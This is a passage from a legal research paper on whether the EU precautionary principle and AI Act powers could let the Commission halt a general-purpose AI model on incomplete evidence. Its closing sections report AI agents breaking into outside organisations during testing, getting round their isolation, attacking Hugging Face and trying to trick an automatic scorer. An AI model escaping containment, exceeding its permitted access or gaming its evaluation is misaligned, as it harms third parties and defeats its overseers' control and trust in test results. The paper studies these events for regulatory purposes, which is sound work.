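The courts have never limited the principle to a list of products. Amodio finds no fixed boundaries on the technologies the principle can cover in *A Post-Normal Science Framework for Rethinking EU AI Governance*. In *Artegodan*, the General Court wrote that the principle should protect health, consumer safety and the environment "in all the Community's spheres of activity". The Court of Justice has since applied it to a Belgian list of the mammals people may keep, to healthy trees in *Pesce* and to travellers in *Nordic Info*.

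The closest precedent for a new technology is *Pillbox 38* (2016), in which the Court upheld EU rules on electronic cigarettes while scientists still disagreed about how harmful the products were. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the Court's view that action was due once there was "serious scientific information" about potential risks from a relatively new product.

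The AI Act's aims also fit the precautionary principle. Article 1 seeks to improve the internal market, promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, and ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows that health and safety remained among these aims after legislators amended the Act in July 2026.

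Suppose tests show that a model gives beginners detailed help with growing a dangerous virus, but nobody knows whether the help is good enough for them to succeed. The possible harm is physical and hard to reverse, and experts can describe how it could happen. The Council faced similar uncertainty in *Pfizer* about virginiamycin, an antibiotic added to animal feed. It could explain how resistant bacteria might spread from farm animals to hospital patients, but did not know how often they did.

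One difference is that somebody would have to decide to misuse the model. The courts have taken human conduct into account before, when they upheld the BSE ban partly because British slaughterhouses were breaking the rules. But nobody can count future bioterrorists the way inspectors could count careless slaughterhouses.

### What the AI Act leaves out

The AI Act does not name the precautionary principle. *The Transformation of European Risk Regulation* (Vargas and De Gregorio, 2026) states that the EU has not formally invoked the principle in any of its digital policies of the last decade. Legislators had put a precautionary clause in Article 7 of the General Food Law, so an AI company could argue that they left one out of the AI Act on purpose.

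Precaution is a general principle of EU law, so it does not depend on each piece of legislation mentioning it. The veterinary directives behind the BSE ban and the medicines directives in *Artegodan* were older than the Treaty's reference to precaution, but the courts still reasoned in precautionary terms.

The AI Act's definition of risk is not much of an obstacle either. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The General Food Law defines risk in nearly the same way and still allows precautionary measures, and the courts have not required a numerical probability. This weakens the argument a company might make that a danger is not a risk if nobody can estimate its probability.

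A company could also object that the Act is about trade, given the powers under which legislators adopted it. Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI Act & UK AI Principles Navigator* reproduces the opening of the Act, which cites Articles 16 and 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 16 covers data protection and Article 114 covers the internal market. Legislators used Article 114 again for the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). But Article 114 requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when its proposals concern health, safety, the environment or consumers, and the e-cigarette rules in *Pillbox 38* were also internal market legislation.

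### What counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act has a separate definition for the risks of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A systemic risk must meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
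- It can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses that build on it.

"Reasonably foreseeable" plainly covers harm that has not happened yet, but it is less clear whether it covers harm that some scientists doubt will ever happen. On a narrow reading, an effect is foreseeable only if experts already understand what would cause it, while on a wider reading it is foreseeable if a well-informed developer would take the possibility seriously. Judges could use the precautionary principle to support the wider reading, much as the Court used it in *Confédération paysanne* to help keep new genetic techniques within the rules on genetically modified organisms. The authority would still need evidence that the risk is more than conjecture.

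The first condition may be harder for the authority to meet. If an older, freely available model gives the same help with growing a virus, the company can argue that the danger, however serious, is not specific to advanced capabilities. The comparison also changes over time, because a model at the frontier today may fall behind it next year without becoming any safer.

The precautionary principle does appear by name in a document that supplements the Act, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Working groups chaired by experts such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio completed its safety and security chapter in July 2025. Developers who sign the chapter recognise the "important role of the Precautionary Principle", particularly where scientific data do not yet allow a complete assessment of a systemic risk. They therefore accept that they should extrapolate from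 current trends in adoption and research when they look for such risks, whereas feed manufacturers never had to consider what the next generation of antibiotics might do.

Another recital puts some of the burden of doubt on developers. They are often expected to use at least state-of-the-art safety measures, unless they can conclusively rule out systemic risk with less advanced ones.

The Code is voluntary, its recitals do not bind courts, and following it is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. But the European Commission tells developers they can rely on this chapter to meet their duties on systemic risk. A company that has done so would find it awkward to argue later that precaution has nothing to do with those duties, though a company that never signed the Code could still make that argument.

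### Physical danger and harm to rights

The cases offer much more support for precaution against physical danger than against harm to rights or democracy. *Nordic Info* extended the principle to restrictions on people, but the harm was a viral disease. Other cases concerned mad cow disease, resistant bacteria, dying olive trees and poisoned bees, which are also biological harms. The EU courts did not have to decide in these cases how to handle scientific uncertainty about damage to equality or to an election.

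The Code requires its signatories to consider four specified risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The weapons risk fits the case law best. A cyberattack fits if it might do something such as shut down a hospital, but less well if it would only cost a bank money. Loss of control could kill people, but experts disagree much more about how it would happen. Manipulation is the hardest to fit, at least when the feared result is a changed vote rather than a suicide.

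Manipulation is a difficult case because data are scarce and because people disagree about what counts as harm. A toxicologist studying a food dye can start from agreement that liver damage is bad. But if researchers established that a chatbot moves 2% of voters towards one party, people would still disagree about whether this was harmful manipulation or ordinary persuasion. Under *Pfizer*, politicians decide how much risk to accept once scientists have described it, but that does not help much with this kind of disagreement.

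A further problem is that "risk" suggests quantities, while the AI Act also covers fundamental rights, which call for a qualitative judgement. The project *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept* at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology starts from this puzzle. An authority can decide that one extra illness per million people is tolerable, but it can hardly set an acceptable amount of unlawful discrimination.

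Precaution is often unnecessary in discrimination cases. If a recruitment system rejects women more often than equally qualified men, an authority can examine its past decisions and apply discrimination law, without having to show that the system might discriminate in future. If the bias also threatens health, as when a hospital system underestimates how ill some groups of patients are, the authority would be wise to base its precautionary case on the health risk.

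### Has digital law moved away from precaution?

Vargas and De Gregorio argue that the EU now deals with uncertainty differently in digital law than in food or environmental law. They compare the AI Act with the EU's legislation on data protection and online platforms, and describe three changes. Companies do much of the risk assessment that public experts used to do. Assessors ask how a technology affects constitutional values, such as fundamental rights and democracy, instead of measuring a dose and its effects. And regulators tend to require continuing corrections, such as bias monitoring and transparency reports, where they might once have imposed a ban.

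The two scholars see this as a response to the power of large technology companies as well as to uncertainty. They still find precautionary elements in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices and its threshold for models with systemic risk. That threshold is an amount of training computation above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities.

Their point about who holds the information is persuasive. The European Medicines Agency sees a company's trial data before a medicine goes on sale, whereas AI regulators depend more on what developers choose to test and disclose. Under the Code, developers write and justify their own criteria for deciding whether a systemic risk is acceptable, and give the Commission's AI Office access to them. In *Pfizer*, the public authority was responsible for setting the threshold of acceptable risk. Nothing in the judgment suggests that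 a company's threshold would bind the Commission, but an authority that has never set its own will struggle to explain why a risk has become unacceptable.

Their contrast between measurable physical hazards and intangible digital ones is less convincing. Nobody had measured the risk from beef or virginiamycin when the authorities acted, and some digital risks are easier to test. Evaluators can count how often a model breaks into a practice computer network, or compare how often a recruitment system rejects men and women. Their account also mainly covers what legislators have done, so it does not settle whether judges may apply a general principle that the legislation does not mention.

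Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds more precaution in the same Act and explains how precaution and proportionality together shape its four tiers. The Act prohibits some uses of AI, tightly regulates high-risk ones, requires openness about others and leaves the rest largely alone. Teichmann treats the prohibitions, such as the one on social scoring, as precaution in practice. In the high-risk tier, developers must anticipate reasonably foreseeable misuse and use state-of-the-art safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. This is similar to the engineering rule "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a company keeps reducing a risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. A risk that is acceptable now may become unacceptable as safety methods improve.

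This helps in deciding how strict a measure should be, but the prohibitions are a poor model for halting a system on incomplete evidence. Legislators banned social scoring because they thought it incompatible with human dignity, not because scientists were unsure of its effects. They would presumably have banned it even if they had known its effects exactly. The computation threshold is a better example of precaution, because legislators could not measure the danger and used the amount of computation as a proxy for it.

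Ebers (2024) questions whether the Act is truly risk-based, and criticises it for relying too little on empirical evidence and lacking a risk-benefit analysis. A precautionary measure needs both the evidence and the analysis. If Ebers is right, the Commission could not take either from the preparatory work for the Act when it wanted to halt a particular model, and would have to produce both itself.

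Amodio argues that environmental law treats uncertainty as a lasting feature of complex systems and a reason to act, while AI governance usually treats it as a temporary gap that better data will close. The Act's risk categories, conformity assessments and industry-led standards are all based on the assumption that somebody can know and control what an AI system will do. Amodio attributes the weak place of precaution in digital law to a choice about competitiveness, which the EU could make differently.

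### The case against precaution for language models

*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues against this kind of regulation. It traces the AI Act to the EU's precautionary tradition, which is almost the reverse of what Vargas and De Gregorio say. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "precaution". The institute counts risk tiers, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards as precaution, whereas Vargas and De Gregorio look for a public authority acting on uncertain science.

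The paper mainly argues that large language models come from a different computing paradigm than older "big data" systems, so risk-management frameworks designed for the older systems suit language models badly. It concludes that regulators should write rules for specific applications case by case. It also repeats the familiar complaints that precaution lacks a sound logical basis, distorts priorities, disguises protectionism and stifles innovation.

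A laboratory can test a feed additive for its one use, but no set of tests before release can cover everything a language model might do, since it can write a poem, a contract or a computer virus. This makes the model's risks more uncertain, and the precautionary principle is meant for uncertain risks. Rules for specific applications are a sensible way to deal with an AI system that advises doctors. They would do little about a model that helps anyone who downloads it to attack a power grid, because the attacker would not be using it in a regulated application.

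### A duty to regulate?

Druzin and colleagues, by contrast, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They say the AI Act does not directly address that threat.

They regard precaution as a general principle of international law because it has spread from environmental law to public health and dangerous technologies. The Rio Declaration applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and they think the alarm among leading AI experts meets that threshold. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as nuclear war. To argue that precaution is a duty, they rely on rulings such as a 2011 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which required states sponsoring seabed activities to guard against harm when there are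 "plausible indications of potential risks". They connect this duty to the human right to life, which existing international courts can enforce.

Several of these steps are open to dispute. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body said in 1998 that the precautionary principle had not yet been authoritatively formulated outside environmental law. The three authors acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that states have not widely accepted a rule requiring developers to prove that their products are safe. They cite *Artegodan*, *Solvay* and *Pillbox 38* as signs that EU law imposes a duty to act. But in all three cases a company was challenging a restriction, so no court had to order an authority to act.

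The survey would also be weak evidence before the EU courts in Luxembourg. It is a good reason to commission a risk assessment but cannot replace one, because it records how worried researchers are without showing how the harm would occur. If the fear of losing control over AI rests only on reasoning about machines that do not exist, a company can argue that the risk is purely hypothetical. Experiments in which current models evade oversight or resist being switched off would give an authority much stronger evidence.

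Critics of such regulation object to its cost. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that AI's benefits are certain while experts do not agree that it threatens human existence. He would postpone regulation until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues respond by citing Sunstein, the best-known critic of precaution, who accepts an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" in *Laws of Fear*. The principle
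applies to potentially catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate, and Sunstein asks only that governments choose the cheapest effective response.

Amodio describes the difficulty as a "zero-infinity" dilemma, in which the probability is close to zero and the damage close to unlimited. Multiplying the two gives no usable answer. EU law avoids this calculation. An authority may accept less risk when the potential harm is more severe, but it still needs evidence that the harm could happen.

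### Should governments wait for better evidence?

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026 by an international group of experts led by Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, serious harm may occur before then.

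In their 2025 paper *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They say the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks, and they list 15 regulatory goals that would serve this aim.

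Rishi Bommasani and colleagues put more emphasis on evidence in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science* the same year. They want policy to be based on scientific understanding rather than hype, and they want governments to act in the meantime to speed up the production of evidence. Both papers support making developers disclose more. They differ mainly on how readily governments should impose other restrictions before that evidence arrives.

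EU precautionary law partly answers the dilemma, because it lets an authority act early but requires it to review the measure as the evidence improves. That suits a field that changes every few months, but reviewing the measure every few years would be far too slow.

The law does less to address Casper and colleagues' worry about who controls the evidence. Unlike pesticide makers, developers of general-purpose AI models do not need approval to release their products in the EU, so they benefit from missing safety data until an authority finds grounds for concern. A developer that runs few tests, or keeps the results to itself, makes those grounds harder to find. An AI regulator that cannot demand test results and access to the model may never find them.

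## Which EU powers could halt an AI system, and what proof does each require?

An authority needs a legal power to halt an AI system, and most such powers come with their own conditions. The Court of Justice held in a case about maize that the precautionary principle can help to interpret those conditions but cannot remove them.

### Why Italy could not ban an authorised maize

In 1998 the Commission authorised the sale of MON 810, a genetically modified maize. In April 2013 the Italian government asked it to ban cultivation as an emergency measure, and sent studies by two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but asked EFSA to examine the studies. Italy banned cultivation in July without waiting for EFSA's answer. In September EFSA reported finding no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures. Italian prosecutors charged Giorgio Fidenato and two other people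 with growing the maize despite the ban, and a court in Udine asked whether the precautionary principle alone could support the ban.

Under Article 7 of the General Food Law, a "possibility of harmful effects" is enough for provisional measures. But the regulation on genetically modified food allows emergency measures against an authorised product only where it is "evident" that the product is likely to pose a "serious risk". The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Fidenato and Others* (2017) that Italy had to meet the stricter condition. National authorities could use the precautionary principle to interpret the emergency rules, but not to relax them. Italy therefore needed new and reliable scientific data showing a significant risk that clearly endangered health or the environment.

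The judges explained that the two thresholds differ because the emergency clause covers only products that the EU has already assessed and authorised, whereas Article 7 covers all food, including products that never went through an authorisation procedure. GAVC Law describes the result as pre-emption, meaning that EU legislation in this field had already settled how far a member state could act on its own. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs* similarly interprets the ruling as motivated by a wish to keep the management of scientific risk under EU control.

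The aloe case, which the Commission lost, shows that it too must respect statutory thresholds, so it must meet any specific level of proof that the AI Act sets. Where the Act does not specify a level, judges would have less reason to be strict than in *Fidenato*, because nobody authorises a general-purpose AI model before its release.

### Warnings and evaluations

The Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models and acts mainly through its AI Office. A member state worried about a model therefore has fewer options than Italy had. Food law allowed Italy to take its own interim measures until the EU decided, provided it met the conditions.

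In June 2026 the Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support enforcement (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (European Commission, *Article 90*). A simple majority of the members must agree (Springlex, *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*, 2025), which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are filled.

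"Reason to suspect" is a low threshold, suited to a warning. "Concrete identifiable risk" probably excludes general unease about powerful AI, much as general misgivings about genetic modification were not enough in *Monsanto*. An alert that a particular model can break into hospital networks would qualify more easily.

The panel can alert the Commission to concerns without being asked. This makes it less likely that the institutions will act without a scientific opinion, as they did in *Alpharma* after the EU's feed committee declined to examine bacitracin zinc. The Commission need not act on an alert, however. According to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which companies lost control of models. It also discussed how well people can monitor models and the prospect of AI that improves itself.

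The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it may do so to check whether a company is meeting its obligations, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert. Article 92 requires no minimum evidence of danger for an investigation into systemic risks. Similarly, the Commission needed less evidence to start a review of neonicotinoids than to restrict them.

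Under the July 2026 rules on evaluations, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and access to the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot monitor the evaluators. A developer that keeps poor test results to itself therefore cannot stop the AI Office from running its own tests, provided the AI Office knows which model to examine and has the staff to do it.

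### Is it easier to halt a model than to fix it?

Article 93 contains the main power to halt a general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do any of three things:

- take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly concern documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
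- implement mitigation measures, where an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The wording of Article 93 is odd because it sets a stricter condition for requesting better safeguards than for requesting a model's withdrawal, which is the harsher measure. Suppose a newly released model is good at attacking hospital software. The Commission would have to evaluate the model and find serious and substantiated concern before it could request better safeguards. Read literally, Article 93 would let it request the model's withdrawal without doing either, if withdrawal was necessary and appropriate.

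Two points support the literal reading. Legislators wrote a condition into the clause on mitigation but not into the clause on withdrawal, and an evaluation could take weeks, which is longer than the hospitals can wait. But a company could answer that legislators left the condition out because the Commission may also need to withdraw a model whose provider refuses to supply its documentation, and a condition about systemic risk would make no sense there. On that view, withdrawal is the last resort for either problem, and the Commission must still show serious and substantiated concern when it acts because of systemic risk.

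Judges could reasonably accept either reading. Even on the literal reading, a withdrawal is "necessary" only if no milder measure would protect people equally well, and the Commission would find that hard to show without examining the model and considering its safeguards. The literal reading therefore removes a procedural step more than it lowers the level of evidence. It would help the Commission most with a short restriction while the AI Office evaluates the model, and least with a permanent withdrawal.

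The Commission can have a "serious and substantiated concern" while the science is still uncertain, because it must substantiate a concern but need not prove a danger. This standard is closer to the "reasonable grounds for concern" in the Commission's Communication on precaution than to the "evident" risk in *Fidenato*. The word "substantiated" excludes conjecture, but *Pfizer* had already done so. The added requirement is that the concern must come from an evaluation under Article 92, so studies by outside researchers would not be enough by themselves.

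### Does a company have to obey a request?

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, which sounds as if a company could decline. A company might also point out that the same article lets the Commission make a company's commitments "binding" by decision, a word legislators would hardly have needed if a request already bound the company. The Commission has added to the doubt by describing its powers as "requiring" risk mitigation but "requesting" a restriction, withdrawal or recall, although Article 93 uses "request" for all of them.

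Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a request under it is in effect an order, because Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 92 also calls the Commission's demand for access to a model a "request", but says that providers "shall" comply.

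If the request is binding, the company can ask the General Court to annul it and can apply for interim relief straight away. If it isn't, the company might have to disobey and wait for a fine before it could sue. Courts usually look at an act's legal effects, not its title, so an immediate challenge would probably be admissible.

However, a fine does not switch a model off. A company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of at most €600 million for ignoring the request, and might earn more than that by continuing to sell the model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine model providers, but not impose penalties that grow every day. The Commission could fine the company again if it continued to refuse, but each decision would take time.

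Article 94 also gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's general market surveillance rules. Under those rules, an authority must state its exact grounds and normally give a company at least ten working days to comment before it acts. If health, safety or another public interest makes the matter too urgent to wait, the authority can act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

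### An emergency power with a doubtful basis

The Commission's clearest power to order a halt is in Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation, which lets it adopt interim measures by decision, including keeping a model off the market. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also make a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that on a first look the company appears to have broken the Act.

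This condition concerns the company's conduct as well as the model's danger. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and mitigate those risks. The Commission could therefore act without proving that a model was dangerous, if it had prima facie evidence that the company had assessed the risks badly or taken too few precautions. A company that had met all the Act's requirements would be harder to stop this way, even if every expert on the scientific panel considered its model dangerous.

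EU competition law has a similar test. In December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Meta was unlawfully keeping competing AI assistants off WhatsApp, and it ordered interim measures on 9 June 2026. Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, a law firm's account, describes the burden of proof as fairly high. The Commission had to show a possible infringement and urgency arising from a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Article 5(3) mentions serious damage but does not require it to be irreparable. The WhatsApp procedure took six months, and it would have to be much faster to stop a model that was helping people attack hospitals.

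A company could also challenge the legal basis of Article 5(3). The Commission adopted the regulation under Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the AI Act, which let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. Neither article mentions interim measures. The Commission may fill in the details of legislation, but it cannot give itself an important new power that the legislature left out.

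The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so Article 5(3) only adds a procedure. This defence is plausible, but the regulation does not cite Article 93 as a legal basis, and an interim order is firmer than a request. The Commission would be safer basing a halt on both Article 93 and Article 5(3).

### AI systems and the authorities that supervise them

A model becomes an AI system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. The European Commission explains that AI agents, which can act on their surroundings as well as answer questions, typically contain a general-purpose model and count as AI systems. An authority worried about an agent can therefore consider the powers over both systems and models.

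Under Article 79, a market surveillance authority must evaluate a system if it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To order a halt, the authority must also find that the system does not comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. It then requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not take adequate action, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. The measure counts as justified across the EU if neither another authority nor the Commission objects within three months, or within 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's outright prohibitions.

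Under Article 79, uncertain evidence of danger can thus start an investigation, but only a breach can lead to a ban. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 79* page lists the kinds of non-compliance that an authority must consider when it reports a national measure, including prohibited practices, failures to meet the requirements for high-risk systems and failures of transparency. The Act imposes no requirements on many other systems, and when the Commission drafted its proposal, it estimated that these would make up 85% of the market. An authority cannot easily find such a system in breach, because almost no rules apply to it.

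Article 82 fills part of this gap. If an authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, it must require the operator to take appropriate measures to remove that risk (Springlex, *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk*). This suits a precautionary case better than Article 79 because the risk alone is enough. The authority could require withdrawal if nothing milder would work. But Article 82 covers only high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or medical devices, so it would not normally cover a general chatbot that nobody intended for such a use.

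The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed when these powers matter and who uses them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment, and until 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety legislation. It also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so until then a company could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk and that Article 82 therefore applies to none.

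The Digital Omnibus also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. The AI Office also supervises AI systems within the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several fields, including critical infrastructure, law enforcement and regulated products.

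For the systems it supervises, the AI Office has the same powers as a national market surveillance authority. It can open an investigation when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance", inspect company premises in the EU and order a company to comply. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover, so it can enforce an order more strongly against a developer's chatbot than against the model inside it.

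A national authority that suspects an infringement can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. In the BSE crisis, the Commission went from the first warning to a worldwide export ban in seven days. The Commission could still move that quickly, but a national authority cannot make it do so.

### Consumer products

The General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) applies to consumer products where more specific EU rules leave a gap. Unlike the AI Act, it names the precautionary principle, and authorities must take due account of that principle when they apply the regulation. They can withdraw or recall dangerous products, and the Commission can adopt EU-wide measures if a product poses a serious risk that national action would not deal with effectively.

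The preamble to the AI Act describes the General Product Safety Regulation as a safety net for AI in products that are not high-risk. Assessors must consider a product's ability to learn and change, where relevant. The regulation would suit a case where a talking toy sometimes encourages children to hurt themselves, even if nobody could say how often or why. An authority could rely on the regulation's reference to precaution in deciding whether incomplete evidence was enough to call the toy dangerous.

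The regulation is less useful against a frontier model. It protects the health and safety of consumers, but many of the people AI might harm, such as patients in a hospital under cyberattack, would not be using the product. It defines a product as an "item", and it is debatable whether that includes software sold by itself. A model that a developer supplies only to businesses may not be a consumer product.

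| Legal power | Covers | Who decides | What the authority needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 90 | General-purpose models | Majority of the scientific panel | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk" | Alert the AI Office |
| AI Act, Article 92 | General-purpose models | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Too little information on compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | Evaluate the model |
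| AI Act, Article 93, mitigation | General-purpose models | Commission | An evaluation giving rise to "serious and substantiated concern" | Request safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 93, withdrawal | General-purpose models | Commission | A measure that is "necessary and appropriate" | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, Article 5(3) | General-purpose models | Commission | Urgency, a risk of serious damage and a "prima facie" infringement | Order interim measures |
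| AI Act, Article 79 | AI systems | National authority or AI Office | "Sufficient reason" to evaluate; a finding of non-compliance to order action | Require correction, withdrawal or recall |
| AI Act, Article 82 | High-risk systems that comply with the Act | National authority or AI Office | A finding that the system still presents a risk | Require measures that remove the risk |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer products | National authorities; sometimes the Commission | A dangerous product, or a serious risk for Commission action | Withdrawal, recall and other measures |

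### Models that the powers may not reach

Most of these powers apply to products on the market, but a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. It also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. The Digital Omnibus left both exclusions unchanged.

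The exclusion for pre-market work does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act uses to mean a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, for its intended purpose. If a model escaped from a laboratory test and attacked a real company, the developer could therefore argue that the exclusion still applied, because it had run a simulated test that went wrong, not a real-world test. This result would be strange, because a company that carefully planned a real-world trial would lose the exclusion, while one that failed to contain a laboratory test would keep it.

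Models that a company uses only internally are in a similar position. According to recital 97, the obligations for general-purpose models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but the recital also excludes models used before release solely for research, development and prototyping. An AI company that keeps its strongest model in-house to write code and design the next model could argue that this exclusion applies.

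The Commission can reasonably answer that some duties begin during development. A provider must notify the Commission when it knows it is developing one of the most advanced models, and that duty would be of little use if the Commission had to ignore the model until its release. But the duty to notify does not itself give the Commission the power to stop development.

Even if the Act does apply, none of the provisions expressly lets the Commission order a company to stop training a model or to stop using one internally. Withdrawal and recall only work for models that have been released. For an unreleased model, the Commission could try to require better containment as a mitigation measure, after an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern. It could also use its interim power to prevent a release.

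Once a model has been released, a halt may come too late. If customers reach the model through the company's own servers, the company can cut off access in the EU within hours. If the company has published the weights, people will have copied them to their own computers, and a recall will not retrieve those copies. A halt on the EU market also does not stop someone elsewhere from using the model against a European hospital.

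These gaps matter more because the EU does not require general-purpose models to be approved before release. The Commission usually has to find the danger itself after release, when the model may already be widely copied or used. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the obligations for general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot yet halt them for breaching those obligations.

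### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission treats informal technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough. Its resources are limited, and before the powers took effect, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

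The first serious test came after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during testing in the summer of 2026. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered external evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of.

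Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers have objected that the AI Act does not apply to the tests because of its research exemption. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If a model was already on sale, the exclusion for work before release does not apply, and the provider already had a duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk. If a model was still unreleased, the Commission would have to show that this duty begins during development, and the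 exemption is a much stronger defence.

An investigation could end in a fine, but it would not halt either company's models. The Commission would have to use a separate power to restrict a model in the meantime. Article 5(3) provides for interim measures "before opening proceedings". On a strict reading, once the Commission opens a formal case, it can no longer use that emergency power against the conduct it is investigating and has to fall back on a request under Article 93.

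## How would a halt on incomplete evidence fare in court?

The EU courts do not seem to have reviewed an order halting an AI model yet, so the three cases below are invented. In each, the Commission restricts a general-purpose model as a precaution, and the developer asks the General Court to annul the restriction.

- Case A: a company sells the model in the EU. During cybersecurity tests, the model broke into the systems of real organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, and independent evaluators have studied what happened.
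- Case B: a company sells the model in the EU and nobody has reported an incident. The Commission's fear rests on theories about advanced AI and forecasts of its progress.
- Case C: the model did alarming things in tests, but only its developer's own staff use it.

Each restriction has to pass the six steps of the *Pfizer* test, from setting an acceptable level of risk to giving reasons for any departure from expert advice. In cases A and B, we assume the Commission has also met the AI Act's conditions.

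### What the Commission could put in the file for case A

The model in case A is invented, but suppose the Commission's file contains findings like those of three real investigations published between August and October 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises, some of which turned out to be impossible. It had intended to keep the agents apart, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them.

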